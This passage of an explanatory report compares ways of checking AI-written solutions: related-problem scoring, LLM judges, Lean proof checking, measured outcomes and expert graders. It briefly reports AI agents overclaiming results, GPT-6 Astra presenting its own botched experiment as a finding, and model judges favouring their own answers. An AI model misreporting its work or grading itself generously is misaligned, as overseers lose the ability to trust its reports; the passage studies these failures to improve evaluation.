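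Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research-level problems written by mathematicians. Each problem came with the mathematician's own solution and nine solutions by language models, four right and five wrong. For comparison, each model also acted as an ordinary judge, scoring every solution 64 times so that both methods used about the same amount of computation.

| Model | AUROC, judging directly | AUROC, related problems | Human solution beats average wrong one, judging directly | Human solution beats average wrong one, related problems |
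|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 53% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 47% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 67% | 81% |

When gpt-oss-120B judged solutions directly, it scored the mathematician's correct solution above the average wrong one on only about half of the problems. Mathematicians often write tersely, and judges may give too much credit for length and conventional formatting. The gap between direct judges' scores for right and wrong solutions also shrank sharply on problems the models could hardly ever solve. It shrank much less when solutions were scored using related problems.

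Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120B, acting as a judge, had rated above average but that scored below average on related problems. Of these, 71% had missing steps, and 31% based an important claim on a named result without deriving it or stating it properly.

The method sometimes does worse than direct judging. With Qwen3-235B, only 52% of the correct solutions written by language models scored above average on related problems, compared with 90% when the model judged directly. On easier contest problems, gpt-oss-20B ranked a correct solution first 94% of the time when judging directly and 86% when using related problems, probably because it could solve the related problems without help. The method's scores also rank solutions without giving the probability that each is correct, so a developer would still need labels to choose a threshold for abstaining.

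Someone also has to supply related problems with known answers. Son and colleagues paid mathematicians about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. Problems generated by a language model also worked, but in a less rigorous test. Mathematicians had already solved all of the main problems, and suitable related problems may be harder to find for an open one.

### Proof checkers and measured results

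For many mathematical questions, a program can make a judge's opinion unnecessary. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, no matter how persuasive the argument is or how unreliable the model that wrote it. In the odds formula, the share of wrong proofs approved is close to zero, so acceptance is strong evidence even if only one attempted proof in a thousand is right. If a proof fails the check, the theorem may still be true and the idea behind the proof may still work, so a failed check is closer to an abstention than to a verdict of "wrong".

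Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a hard question, the formal version may be easy, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. A person has to compare the two statements, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

*OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long. No approval judge could have settled whether the proof was correct by predicting what a reader would think of those pages.

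Nie and colleagues mention weaker checks of the same type in other fields. A program can run code on inputs designed to break it, or test whether a physics answer obeys conservation laws. Such tests can show that an answer is wrong but don't prove that it is right. The researchers left these checks out of their validators because they wanted methods that worked in every subject, and no such program exists for many questions about history or half-remembered novels.

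Sometimes the result itself can be measured. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a new method for training models. The target was the improvement from a recent human invention that the agents had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of it. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and such false claims are a good reason to measure the improvement instead of asking an agent or a judge how well the work went.

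### Expert graders

When no proof checker or measurement is available, developers still rely on experts. Epoch AI also tests models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count that as a failed task because a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes.

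One of those mistakes would be easy for an LLM judge to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The failures were real, so a judge that only compared the conclusion with the data might well have approved it. To catch the error, a grader had to check whether the experiment was set up properly.

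In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported the next round of tests, which included newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch has that standard because people already do these tasks well, an advantage graders would not have on an unsolved question.

A model that grades in place of an expert may favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. In Nie and colleagues' trial, o3 was less biased than the smaller o3-mini, but with simple prompts it still overrated its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. Repeating the three checks and requiring unanimous votes removed most of this bias. If a developer has to use a model to grade open-ended work,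 it seems sensible to choose one from a different company than the model being graded, and to have an expert grade a sample.
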